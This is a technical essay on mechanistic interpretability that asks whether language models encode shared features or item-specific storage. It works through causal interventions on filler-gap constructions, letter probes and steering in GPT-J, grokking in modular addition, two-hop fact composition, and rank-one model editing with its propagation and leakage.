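In the question "Who did the man like?", "who" is the object of "like", even though it comes first. Linguists call the fronted phrase a *filler* and the empty place after the verb a *gap*. After "Who did the man like", a model should predict the end of the question, but after "Did the man like" it should predict an object such as "him".

In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) tested whether Pythia models handle seven filler-gap constructions with the same feature. The constructions included direct questions, embedded questions, relative clauses, topicalisation ("The boy, the man liked"), clefts ("It was the boy that the man liked") and pseudo-clefts ("Who the man liked was …"). Each sentence had a partner that differed in the filler and contained no gap.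 In every layer and at each position from the filler onwards, they used DAS to learn a direction from one construction, or from all but one, and applied it to the others.

They measured the effect with a score called *ODDS*:

ODDS = log [P(base answer) / P(source answer)] before the change + log [P(source answer) / P(base answer)] after it

Suppose "him" is ten times as likely as a question mark before the intervention and a tenth as likely afterwards. Each term is then log 10, or 2.3, so ODDS is 4.6. A value of 0 means the relative odds did not change. ODDS is averaged over sentences, so it does not measure how many of them changed. An average of 4.6 could mean that every sentence moved by 4.6, or that half moved by 9.2 and the rest by 0.

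In sentences with one clause, the directions had significantly larger effects on other filler–gap constructions than on two control tasks, at every position tested. One control was the choice between "is" and "are". The other compared verbs that need an object with verbs that don't. The second control is more informative because its possible next words are a full stop and "him", as in several of the constructions, so a direction that merely raised the score of the full stop would have worked on it too. The constructions also have different endings, and transfer was particularly strong into pseudo-clefts, where the word to predict after the gap is "was".

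The sharing was incomplete. The effect was larger when the two fillers matched in animacy, even within one construction. Embedded questions and relative clauses responded less to directions learned on other constructions. Rare constructions tended to respond more than frequent ones. Directions learned on frequent constructions transferred somewhat better, though those learned on relative clauses, the most frequent construction, transferred poorly. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that frequent constructions develop their own mechanisms, which the model then uses for rarer constructions that resemble them. This account is plausible but not well tested, since the study covered only seven constructions.

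The shared feature also depended on the structure of the sentence. Boguraev and colleagues applied directions learned on single-clause sentences to sentences with the filler and the gap in different clauses. The directions worked up to the first noun, but the two kinds of sentence are indistinguishable until then. The effect fell at the first verb and recovered at the second, where the gap could occur.

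Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, repeated the experiment on a much smaller model, trained on about 100 million words of the kind that children might encounter. They compared direct questions, which are common, with topicalisation, which is rare. Each figure is the average ODDS in the best layer and position:

| Direction learned on | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalisation |
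|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalisation | 7.82 | 9.79 |

A direction learned on the other construction had 63 to 74 per cent of the effect of one learned on the construction being tested. Desai and Nair describe the result as a shared mechanism that is sensitive to items. The result is clear evidence of sensitivity to the construction. As in the larger models, transfer was better when the fillers matched in animacy. The result is weaker evidence about individual words, because the sentences all combine the same 50 subject nouns and 30 verbs, so a held-out sentence usually rearranges words that the search had already used.

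The result also depended on how far training had progressed. For a direction learned and tested on questions, ODDS was about 0.8 after 1 million tokens, around 3 after 10 million, and above 8 only after about 50 million. A weak effect early in training could therefore mean that the model hasn't learned the construction yet, rather than that it stores examples separately.

### Whether token embeddings contain letters

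Letters are a good case for this test because every word has them and the right answer is always known. They are also a difficult case, because the model receives tokens as numbers and has to learn their spelling indirectly. Studies differ on whether the embedding contains a token's spelling. If it does, the embedding is the earliest place to intervene.

Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, trained probes on the embeddings of single tokens of at least five letters, using four models with about 7 billion parameters. Their non-linear probes found the first letter with over 80 per cent accuracy in three of the models, but did worse on each later letter. They report in a footnote that a linear probe could not extract the letters, but give no figures. The models themselves could spell much better than the probes. Llama 3 8B, for example, spelled 94 per cent of the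 tokens perfectly.

Hiraoka and Inui conclude that higher layers reconstruct most of the spelling. In Llama 3 8B, probes improved sharply a little before the middle of the network. But these probes read the activation just before the model outputs each letter, so in later layers they may detect the letter about to be produced rather than a stored spelling.

Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, reached a different conclusion with linear probes on 16 models. They read the activations of a word such as "cat" in the sentence "The word 'cat' appears in this sentence", which does not call for spelling the word. Their baseline was the best prediction available from simple properties such as the word's length and the set of letters in it. For the last letter, the probe beat this baseline by 31 percentage points on average. At layer 0, the embedding,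 it already led by about 23 points, or 73 per cent of that margin. For the first letter, the embedding accounted for 53 to 56 per cent of the margin.

Different models are unlikely to explain the whole disagreement, since both studies included an 8-billion-parameter model from the Llama 3 family. The choice of words probably matters more. Acharya and colleagues included words made of several tokens, and kept test words, but not their tokens, out of the training set. If "talking" and "walking" both end in the token "ing", a probe trained on one can predict the last letter of the other from that token alone. This doesn't show that different tokens share a direction for G. Hiraoka and Inui excluded words of several tokens to avoid such shortcuts.

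In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, Sato and Sasano (2026) trained a small GPT-style model and used non-linear probes to predict whether a token contained a given letter. Accuracy also fell with token length, from 80 per cent for tokens of up to three letters to 62 per cent for those of seven or more, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Long tokens are also more likely to contain any given letter, so a probe can do well by detecting length. When Sato and Sasano matched the tokens for length, accuracy for GPT-J fell from 88 to 84 per cent.

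They also investigated where the information comes from by replacing every token's string with a random one throughout the training text, so that "she" might always appear as "wij". This kept the grammar and meaning of the sentences but removed any link between spelling and meaning. Probe accuracy fell from 67 to 54 per cent, so much of what the embedding contains about letters seems to come from such links. For example, many English adverbs end in "ly", so a direction for "contains Y" may partly be a direction for adverbs. Changing it could alter a word's grammar as well as its spelling, so the lists in the test need to match in word class.

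### Adding and removing a first letter

In *linear encoding of character level information in gpt j*, MW and JB probed GPT-J's embeddings for letter information and then changed it. They trained a linear probe for each possible first letter, which gave 26 directions. The direction closest to a token's embedding matched its first letter for 98.7 per cent of the 46,893 alphabetic tokens. When prompted for the first letter, GPT-J was right for 96.7 per cent.

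MW and JB tried to give 100 random tokens a new first letter by adding the direction for that letter to each token. They tested three random letters per token, and GPT-J gave the new letter in about 94 per cent of the 300 trials. Nearly all the failures involved Q, X, Y or Z, whose probe vectors were the shortest. When MW and JB made all the added vectors the same length, the success rate rose to 98 per cent. The model therefore uses these directions in much the same way for very different tokens.

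The result depended on the size of the change. A typical GPT-J embedding lies at a distance of about 1 from the average embedding. Adding a vector of length 0.61 usually changed the letter, with some loss of meaning. A vector half that length almost never changed the letter, and one twice that length almost always did, but at the larger size the model often gave wrong definitions, such as defining "evidence" as a person who is not a member of a family, clan or tribe. Large changes in any random direction produced similar definitions, so a high success rate at that size would show little about letters. Researchers should report results for several sizes, along with outputs that ought to stay the same, such as definitions.

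Removing a letter was much harder than adding one. MW and JB removed the component of each token's embedding along the direction for its first letter, but GPT-J still gave that letter for about 94.5 per cent of some 1,000 tokens. A researcher who tested only removal would have measured propagation of about 5 per cent and might have concluded that GPT-J stores first letters separately.

One reason is that, for many tokens, the embedding points slightly towards the right letter and slightly away from the other 25. After removal, the score for the right letter is 0 and the others are still negative, so the right letter remains the best match. Picking the closest direction still gave the right letter for 74 per cent of the tokens. It would have been better to replace the letter with another, as in the invented test.

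Competition can't be the whole explanation. MW and JB next reversed the letter's direction instead of removing it, so that the embedding pointed away from its own first letter. Picking the closest direction then failed to identify the first letter for 97.5 per cent of tokens, but GPT-J itself failed for only 25 per cent. Some other information about the first letter must have remained, but the experiment doesn't show whether it was a second shared direction or specific to each token. Backup copies can hide a shared feature completely. If a model adds up two copies of strength 1 and needs a total of only 0.5, removing either copy doesn't change the model's answer. Feature absorption can cause the same problem when the direction comes from a sparse autoencoder.

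No published study seems to have run the full test for letters on words in general in an ordinary pretrained model, with held-out words, a leakage count and both comparison directions. The experiments on GPT-J come closest. They give good evidence that the model can read a first letter from a shared direction, but MW and JB scored their probes on the entire set of tokens, so the results don't show how well the directions work on tokens that weren't used to find them.

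### Why the answer depends on the site

Propagation can reach 100 per cent even if a model stores every item separately. Suppose a model has one entry for each word that begins with S, and each entry adds the same direction to the residual stream. The final matrix turns that direction into a high score for "S". Replacing it with the direction for "T" after the entries have acted would change every answer. Before the entries act, the words have no common direction to replace, so propagation would be close to zero.

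To study how models choose between "a" and "an", *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* changed a single direction at the position where the model predicts the article. The test used 1,000 held-out examples where the model preferred "a" and 1,000 where it preferred "an". In the late layers of three models, the change reversed up to 84 to 90 per cent of the choices, depending on the model. A model that stored an article separately for each word could produce the same result, because its preference must also eventually become a score for "a" or "an". The experiment with artificial tokens is better evidence of sharing because it changed the embedding, before the model could look up anything about the word.

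A site can also be too late in the network to show sharing that exists. In *What's in a Name?*, the direction for drug affixes had little effect when taken from layer 23, possibly because attention had already copied the relevant information to other positions. Testing only that layer would have shown low propagation, which could have been mistaken for evidence of separate storage.

The position of the intervention in the text also matters. Acharya and colleagues found that a linear probe on a word's own tokens predicted the word's length no better than their baseline. At the position where the model answers a question about length, after three worked examples, the probe beat the baseline by 38 points. Intervening along a direction for length would therefore probably fail at the word but might succeed at the answer, even if the model computes every word's length the same way.

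The better position for probing the last letter depends on the model. In Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, a probe beat the baseline by 31 points at the word and 26 at the answer. In Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, the margins were 34 and 43. Acharya and colleagues made no interventions, so these results show where to test but not which information the models use.

A researcher should run the test at several layers and positions and report how many items change in each case. If the same direction works across items from the embedding onwards, the model encodes the component in a common form from the start. If a common direction appears only near the output, the model may still handle each item separately in earlier steps.

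Finding a direction that works in the embedding still leaves open how the model stores the component. If "stone" is a single token, its row of the embedding matrix holds the information that it begins with S, and changing that row directly affects no other token. But GPT-J responds to the same first-letter directions in nearly any row, so the later weights that use them must be largely shared. The model would then store the letter separately for each token and read it with a shared mechanism. Editing the weights that read the direction could therefore change the first letter for thousands of tokens, rather than the one token that editing a single row would change.

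## Checking the test on small models whose storage is known

The removal experiment on GPT-J would have suggested, on its own, that the model stores first letters separately. Only a second experiment showed that this was misleading. Researchers usually have no independent record of how a large model stores its items. If they have tried a test only on such models, they don't know how often it wrongly indicates separate storage or shared features.

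It therefore makes sense to try the test first on a model whose storage the researcher knows. This could be a model small enough for people to work out what its weights compute, or one trained on facts the researcher invented at random. The second kind of model can't derive any of these facts from the others, so it has to store them all, and the researcher controls which facts appear together in the training data.

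### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

In modular addition, sums wrap round as they do on a clock, so if the hours run from 0 to 112, 100 + 50 makes 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. They also introduced a way to track, throughout training, how much of a model's performance comes from a shared mechanism and how much from memorised answers.

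The transformer soon answered every training sum correctly but did badly on sums outside the training data. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those other sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. Such a jump, long after a model has memorised its training data, is called *grokking*. Researchers first reported it in 2022, also in small models.

Nanda and colleagues worked out the finished model's method from its weights. The embedding turns a number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the *frequency*. These are the coordinates of a point that has travelled a × k/113 of the way round a circle. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, for which there are standard identities:

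cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The attention and MLP layers compute the left-hand sides from the right-hand sides. The final matrices then give each possible answer c a score based on

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.

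A single frequency would not clearly separate the right answer from the wrong ones. With k = 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 is 112, one short of a full turn of 113. The model therefore added up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is off by 8 scores about 1.4.

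Each of the five frequencies contributes to every sum, whereas each arithmetic neuron in Llama3-8B helped with only some problems. The frequencies are therefore a very clear case of shared features.

### Removing the shared frequencies, or keeping only them

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by ablation. They wrote the model's output scores as a sum of waves, deleted some of the waves, and measured the *loss*, which is low when the model gives the right answer a high probability. Deleting any one of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably. Deleting everything else lowered the loss by 70 per cent, so the rest had been slightly harmful.

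They also removed ten directions from the MLP activations, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 produced by giving all 113 answers the same probability, so almost nothing useful remained in the finished model.

The same ablations are more informative during training, when the model may also hold memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues used two measures. *Restricted loss* is the loss when the model keeps only the five frequencies, so it shows how well the shared mechanism would do alone. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training sums when only those five frequencies are removed. Memorised answers should be spread over all the frequencies, so removing five frequencies should barely raise the loss of a model that only memorises.

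| Passes through the data | Loss on training sums | Loss on other sums | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high | falls |
| 1,400–9,400 | stays low | stays high | starts to fall | rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | stays low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

In the first period, the model memorises the training sums without using the five frequencies. In the second, it relies on them increasingly, even for sums it had already memorised. It suddenly improves on sums outside the training set only in the third period, when it loses its memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute that loss to *weight decay*, a training rule that continually shrinks the weights and so favours the mechanism that needs less weight. Without weight decay or something similar, their models did not grok.

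Failing on new items doesn't prove that a model has no shared feature. During the second period, the model would have got most new sums wrong, and a researcher might have concluded that it only memorised, but ablations would have revealed a shared mechanism already at work on the training sums. The same sum can also depend on both kinds of storage at once, in proportions that change during training.

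The method requires the researcher to know the five frequencies already. Nanda and colleagues took them from the finished model and then used them to analyse earlier copies. Dividing the model in two also assumes that only the generalising and memorising mechanisms matter for the loss. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), which isolates the shared part in a similar way by projecting the output scores onto the trigonometric directions, states this assumption as a hypothesis. If a third mechanism mattered, some of the remainder would not be memorised.

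The frequencies also vary between networks. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), changing the training settings can produce a different mechanism, and networks with a single MLP layer and no attention used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers. For 113 numbers, that would be all 56 distinct frequencies. Removing five would then separate very little, even though the network shares every frequency across all its sums.

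Multiplication on the same kind of clock gave a more serious false negative. Earlier analyses had found nearly every frequency in use, which suggested a method much harder to interpret than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to looking for the wrong frequencies. On a clock with 7 hours, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 3² gives 2, 3³ gives 6 and 3⁵ gives 5. Multiplying 2 by 6 can therefore be done by adding their exponents, 2 and 3, to get 3⁵, which is 5. When the analysis orders the numbers by exponent instead of by size, a few frequencies describe the embedding, and the neurons fall into clear groups. The networks had turned multiplication into addition. A researcher who tested only the ordinary frequencies would have missed the sharing, even with a careful test, because they were testing the wrong component.

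### A second copy of the same fact

Most facts, unlike sums, don't follow a rule. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) generated random facts of the form (e0, r1) → e1, where e0 and e1 are entities and r1 is a relation. For example, this fact might be "Ann's teacher is Bob", and a second fact, (e1, r2) → e2, might be "Bob was born in Leeds". The two-step question (e0, r1, r2) is then "Where was Ann's teacher born?" The answer is Leeds (e2). Bob (e1), whom the question doesn't mention, is the *bridge* entity that links the two facts.

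An eight-layer transformer trained on 40,000 facts, 20 for each of 2,000 entities, and on 273,600 two-step questions that combined these facts. The questions used only 95 per cent of the facts, and the model saw the other 5 per cent only on their own.

The model had learned its training data after about 14,000 steps, but at that point it could answer at most 9 per cent of new questions that combined facts from the familiar 95 per cent. After about 50 times as much training, it could answer nearly all of them. It did not improve on questions that combined facts from the other 5 per cent, even after 2 million steps.

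To see why, Wang and colleagues used interchange interventions, swapping in activations from slightly different questions. Early in training, replacing the activation that held the bridge entity had very little effect on the final answer, so the model had most likely stored the answer to each two-step question separately, without first identifying Bob. After grokking, the lower layers found Bob from "Ann" and "teacher", and the upper layers found Leeds from "Bob" and "born in".

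The second method needs far less storage. Keeping every fact and every training question separately takes 40,000 + 273,600 = 313,600 entries. Looking facts up in two steps takes at most 80,000, which is one copy of each fact for the lower layers and another for the upper layers. Wang and colleagues argue that weight decay favours the smaller total. Grokking happened sooner with stronger weight decay and with a higher ratio of two-step questions to facts, which supports their argument.

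The second copy is necessary because each layer has its own weights. The lower layers can store Bob's birthplace and use it to answer a direct question about him. But when the question is where Ann's teacher was born, the model doesn't identify the teacher as Bob until the middle layers. By then it can no longer use what the lower layers store, so the upper layers need their own copy.

Suppose a researcher edits the lower copy so that Bob was born in York. The model would answer York when asked about Bob but Leeds when asked about Ann's teacher. The edit would not propagate to questions like the one about Ann's teacher, even though each copy could be used for many questions. The model would have two copies of the fact, rather than a single entry or a separate answer for every question.

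The missing second copy also explains the failure on the other 5 per cent. Training never required the model to use those facts in a second step, so the model never learned to store them in the upper layers.

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by varying the two steps independently. Their model eventually learned to answer questions whose first fact came from the 5 per cent and whose second came from the familiar 95 per cent, but it never learned to answer questions whose first fact came from the 95 per cent and whose second came from the 5 per cent. We would expect this if only the second step requires an extra copy. When they trained the upper layers further on the 5 per cent, presenting each fact as activations rather than tokens, accuracy on the failed questions improved substantially.

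Zhang and colleagues also studied whether the model represents Bob the same way regardless of which fact leads to him. In a question about Ann's teacher, they replaced the activation for Bob with one taken from a different fact, such as "Carla's neighbour is Bob". Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong. Later the answer stayed correct, and the rate at which it did so rose together with accuracy on new combinations. The model apparently began with a different representation of Bob for each fact that led to him and ended with one that all those facts shared.

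Whether a model needs two copies of a fact depends on the task as well as the architecture. Wang and colleagues also trained a transformer to compare two entities, for example by age. The model could look up both ages at the same time, in the same lower layers, so one copy of each fact was enough. This model did generalise to facts it had never seen in a comparison.

Another way to avoid the second copy is to share weights between the lower and upper layers. When Wang and colleagues had the last four layers share the weights of the first four, the model began to combine facts it had seen only separately. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) used a *looped* transformer, which ran a four-layer block several times, feeding its output back in as input. Two passes were enough for some success on these combinations, while a model with eight separate layers had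 none.

### One edit in four architectures

If a looped model needs only one copy of a fact, one might expect an edit to that fact to reach every question that depends on it. Niu (2026), in *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, tested this on the same kind of random facts, using four architectures that combine two design choices:

- The plain transformer has 12 separate layers.
- The loop runs a block of three layers four times.
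- The memory model has 12 separate layers and a shared memory, which it reads after layers 3, 6 and 9.
- The loop with memory runs the three-layer block four times and reads a shared memory after each of the first three passes.

The memory consists of 128 small networks called *experts* and a router that chooses two of them each time the memory is read. With 40,000 facts, each expert holds an average of about 312. Niu trained every architecture five times from different random starting points, or *seeds*. The plain transformer never exceeded 10 per cent accuracy on two-step questions about facts it had seen only on their own, while the other three architectures exceeded that with every seed.

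Niu first checked where the loop with memory stores its facts. Switching the memory off reduced recall of single facts from 99.8 to 33 per cent, so most but not all of the storage is there. For every fact tested, the model relied mainly on the same expert whether it answered a direct question or used the fact as the second step of a longer one. Niu therefore found no sign of the second copy that Wang and colleagues inferred in a plain transformer.

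The edit changed the fact used in the *first* step, for example by changing Ann's teacher from Bob to Carla. It was a simplified form of the rank-one edit that researchers use on real facts. In the models with a memory, it altered one row of weights in the expert that held the fact. In the others, it altered a few columns of an MLP layer's output matrix.

Niu used only two-step questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand, and counted them only if the edit had changed the direct answer to "Carla". The edit propagated if the model now gave Carla's birthplace as the birthplace of Ann's teacher. Any other new answer counted as a failure. The table gives the share of questions to which the edit propagated:

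| Seed | Loop with memory | Memory only | Loop only | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 | 0.713 | 0.112 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.919 | 0.726 | 0.107 | 0.000 |
| 3 | 0.778 | 0.738 | 0.297 | 0.033 |
| 4 | 0.851 | 0.955 | 0.088 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0.874 | 0.916 | 0.039 | 0.012 |
| Average | 0.863 | 0.810 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

The lowest score among models with a memory is more than twice the highest score among models without one. Failed edits don't explain the difference. The direct edit worked every time in the loop and the plain transformer, but sometimes failed in the models with a memory. The worst case was the first seed of the memory-only model, where the edit worked for only 157 of 232 facts. Even if every failed edit counted as a failure to propagate, that seed would still score roughly 0.48.

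Counting any changed answer as a success would have been misleading. In the third seed of the plain transformer, the edit changed about 33 per cent of the two-step answers, but only 3 per cent changed to the predicted answer.

### How far the edit leaked

Leakage looked very small at first. When Niu checked 50 unrelated facts after each edit, about 1.5 per cent of them changed in the loop with memory, and none changed in the loop without memory or the plain transformer.

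The results were much worse for facts stored in the same expert as the edited one. Niu measured these only in the loop with memory. More of them changed when their activations were more similar to those of the edited fact. The share that changed was 5 per cent for a cosine similarity below 0.2, 21 per cent between 0.2 and 0.4, and 50 per cent between 0.4 and 0.6.

A random sample is a poor way to detect this kind of leakage. If the facts are spread evenly over 128 experts, a sample of 50 will on average contain less than one fact from the edited expert. The comparison items should therefore include some likely to share a site with the edited item, as well as unrelated ones.

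Changing all 320 rows of the expert instead of one hardly improved propagation, which was already about 99 per cent on the facts the model knew best. But it raised the share of facts in that expert that changed from 6–30 per cent, depending on the seed, to 78–92 per cent.

### Reusing a computation without having one place to edit

The loop and the memory both let a model use a fact in a combination it has never seen, but only the memory made the fact easy to edit. The memory stores each fact at a small, identifiable site that the model reads every time it needs the fact. The loop reuses all its weights on every pass, but the information about Ann's teacher may be spread over many of them, so an edit to a few columns can change the direct answer without changing what the next pass reads. Whether an edit propagates therefore depends both on reusing the computation and on having one editable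 site.

The loop shows that the test can mislead. It can combine some facts that it learned only individually, so it can't have a stored answer for each of those combinations. Yet in most seeds propagation was about 10 per cent or less, which a researcher studying an unfamiliar model could easily have mistaken for evidence of separate storage.

Niu measured propagation on combinations of the familiar facts, the only kind the plain transformer could answer. This complicates the warning, because the looped model may also have memorised some of these answers, in which case part of the low figure would reflect real item-specific storage.

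The plain transformer's result is also hard to interpret. Niu edited the first-step fact, which Wang and colleagues' model looks up in its lower layers whether or not a second step follows, so a second copy of the fact can't explain the result. The experiment doesn't show whether the plain transformer answered the two-step questions from memorised answers, as Niu suggests it may have, or whether the edit changed the direct answer at a layer after the one where attention passes on the bridge entity. Editing the second-step fact would have tested directly for a second copy, but Niu didn't do this.

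The evidence is also limited because it comes from one author's study of small models that learned random facts, with five seeds for each architecture. Niu does not claim that the result extends to models trained on ordinary text. Five seeds are enough to separate the models with a memory from those without, but not to show that the two models with a memory are equally good. The description of the loop as an intermediate case depends largely on the third seed.

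The edits were also made under different conditions. Niu located facts in detail in the loop with memory but ran no comparable search in the loop alone, and changed different kinds of weights in the two. If a wider search of the loop alone found a site from which edits did propagate, the loop's low score would be a failure of the test.

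## Editing a fact in a trained language model

Niu's edits to small models were a simplified form of *Rank-One Model Editing* (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). ROME changes one matrix of a trained model so that the model gives a new answer to one factual question, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris instead of Seattle. Because the change has a simple form, one can calculate which other items it will move in the edited layer, and by how much. This gives a precise account of what propagation and leakage measure. It is more doubtful whether an edit also shows how the model originally stored the fact.

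### Finding a layer to edit

Meng and colleagues used *causal tracing* to choose where to edit. The method takes three runs of the model. In the first, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the second, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the words "The Space Needle", and the model usually no longer gives that answer. In the third, the researcher keeps the same noise but restores a single activation to its value from the first run. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that activation carried information the answer depends on.

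Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 activation at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only an MLP layer's contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues inferred that the middle MLP layers retrieve facts at the end of the name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

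### Writing a new value for one key

An MLP layer computes the activations of its neurons and then multiplies them by a matrix W. ROME treats W as a memory in which the neuron activations at the end of the name are the *key*, k, and the layer's output, Wk, is the *value*.

To edit a fact, the researcher needs the subject's key, k\*, and a value, v\*, that produces the new answer. ROME takes k\* as the average of the keys that the name has after 50 short random texts. It finds v\* by gradually adjusting a vector, inserted as the layer's output, until the model completes the prompt with "Paris". A penalty discourages vectors that change how the model completes "The Space Needle is a". The edited matrix is then

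W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

C is the *uncentred covariance* of the keys, which is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text (Meng and colleagues used Wikipedia) without first subtracting the average key. The added matrix is one column multiplied by one row, so its effect depends only on the key's component along one direction, and it changes the output along only one direction.

The edit uses C to limit side effects. The added matrix is ruᵀ, where r = v\* − Wk\* is the required change in k\*'s value. To give k\* its new value, u must satisfy uᵀk\* = 1. The value of any other key k then shifts by r × uᵀk, and the average of (uᵀk)² over ordinary text is uᵀCu. Of the vectors that satisfy the condition, u = C⁻¹k\* / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*) makes this average smallest.

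Meng and colleagues tested the method on 7,500 false facts. After the edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100 per cent of cases, after rounding, and in 96.4 per cent of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects that should have kept the old answer, the model still gave that answer the higher probability in 75.4 per cent of cases, compared with 78.1 per cent before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact did worse, at 87.9 per cent for rephrased prompts and 40.4 per cent for similar subjects.

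### How far an edit reaches

Multiplying the edited matrix by another item's key gives

W′k = Wk + (v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The other item moves by the edited item's shift multiplied by a single number, which I will call its *reach*. An item with a reach of 1 moves by the whole shift, and one with a reach of 0 doesn't move.

For an example with two neurons, let C have 4 and 1 on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so that the first neuron is usually more active than the second. Let k\* be (2, 1). Then C⁻¹k\* is (0.5, 1) and k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\* is 2. The last column shows what the reach would be if the formula left out C:

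| Item | Key | Reach | Reach without C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited name | (2, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Another name for the same subject | (2, 0.8) | 0.9 | 0.96 |
| Similar subject | (2, 0) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Dissimilar subject | (2, −1) | 0 | 0.6 |

All four keys have the same first number, which without C would account for more than half of the shift to the dissimilar subject. C gives less weight to directions that are strong in many keys, so the edit depends more on what distinguishes the edited name.

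If the shift is (−1, 3), the other name for the subject moves by (−0.9, 2.7). Whether the answer for that name changes also depends on how strongly the model favoured the old answer. Suppose the full shift raises the score of "Paris" by 10 relative to "Seattle", and the model had favoured "Seattle" by 6 for every item. If the later layers pass the shift on proportionally, an item that receives 0.9 of the shift gains 9, which is enough to change its answer, while an item that receives 0.5 gains only 5 and keeps its old answer. Counting changed answers can therefore make a gradual difference between keys look like a sharp boundary.

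In a real layer, the average reach over ordinary text is small. By the formula, the average squared reach is 1 / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*), and the average of the denominator over ordinary keys is the number of neurons. With 6,400 neurons, a typical reach would be about 1/80. An edit can therefore leave almost all randomly chosen facts unchanged and still disturb subjects whose keys are close to the edited one, as Niu found for facts stored in the same expert.

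The formula also shows a weakness in the method. A model processes text from left to right, so "The Space Needle is located in" and "The Space Needle was designed by" produce exactly the same key at the end of the name, and the edit applies equally to both prompts. The model's answer about the architects stays the same only if v\* is chosen so that its effect in later layers is to change the location and nothing else.

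### Evidence that keys determine leakage

Later methods build on the same idea. MEMIT makes many edits at once and spreads them over several layers. AlphaEdit also restricts each edit to directions that are almost absent from a large sample of keys, so it barely changes the layer's output for those keys.

In *SUIT*, Park, Kim and Jo (2025) examined which part of the key causes an edit to affect other subjects. They collected keys for 10,000 entities and found the directions that were strong in nearly all of them. Measured by squared length, these common directions accounted for about 46 per cent of AlphaEdit's effect on the edited subjects in Llama 3 8B, but 81 per cent of its effect on similar subjects that it should not have changed. Much of the unintended effect therefore comes from features that many subjects share.

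Park and colleagues' method removes the common directions from k\* before the edit and also restricts the new value. After 1,000 edits, the model still gave the original answer for 74.2 per cent of the similar subjects, compared with 31.0 per cent under AlphaEdit. This supports the reach formula, although the gain came from both changes together. AlphaEdit's figure rose to 72.7 per cent under a looser score, which only required the model to give the old answer a higher probability than the new one.

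Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared five editing methods on GPT-J in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, with similar results. Facts that should stay the same were damaged more when their keys were closer to the edited fact's key. Facts that should change were updated most successfully when their keys were moderately close, and sometimes less successfully when their keys were very close. The lower success makes sense if the related fact needs a different new answer, because the edit pushes all nearby keys in the same direction. The evidence is correlational, since they did not vary the keys independently of the facts.

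### Aliases, categories and other languages

Editing a fact can change the model's output for items that share the edited component, such as another name for the same person. It can also change the answers to questions that require reasoning from the new fact. The first effect is much more direct evidence about whether the model shares features across items.

Aliases are the simplest case to test. If an edit to "Prince" also works for "Prince Roger Nelson", the model probably gives the two names similar keys by the edited layer. Names with no words in common, such as "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens", are a stricter test. The researcher should also check whether the edit changes what the model outputs about other musicians or writers.

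Edits to categories are harder to interpret. Suppose a researcher changes "birds lay eggs" to "birds bear live young" and then asks the model about robins, sparrows and lizards. If only the answers about robins and sparrows change, the model may use a shared direction for birds, or it may identify a robin as a bird and then retrieve the fact about birds. If no answers change, the model may store a separate entry for each bird, or it may store a general fact about birds but not use it when the question names a robin. If the researcher instead edits only the fact about robins, a change in the answer about sparrows counts as leakage rather than success.

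An edit can also move a subject into a new category. For example, researchers can make the model treat a trout as a mammal, then test whether it predicts that the trout has lungs. This is closer to a test of reasoning than of feature sharing, because the model has to combine the trout's new category with information about mammals, and it may have stored "has gills" for the trout directly.

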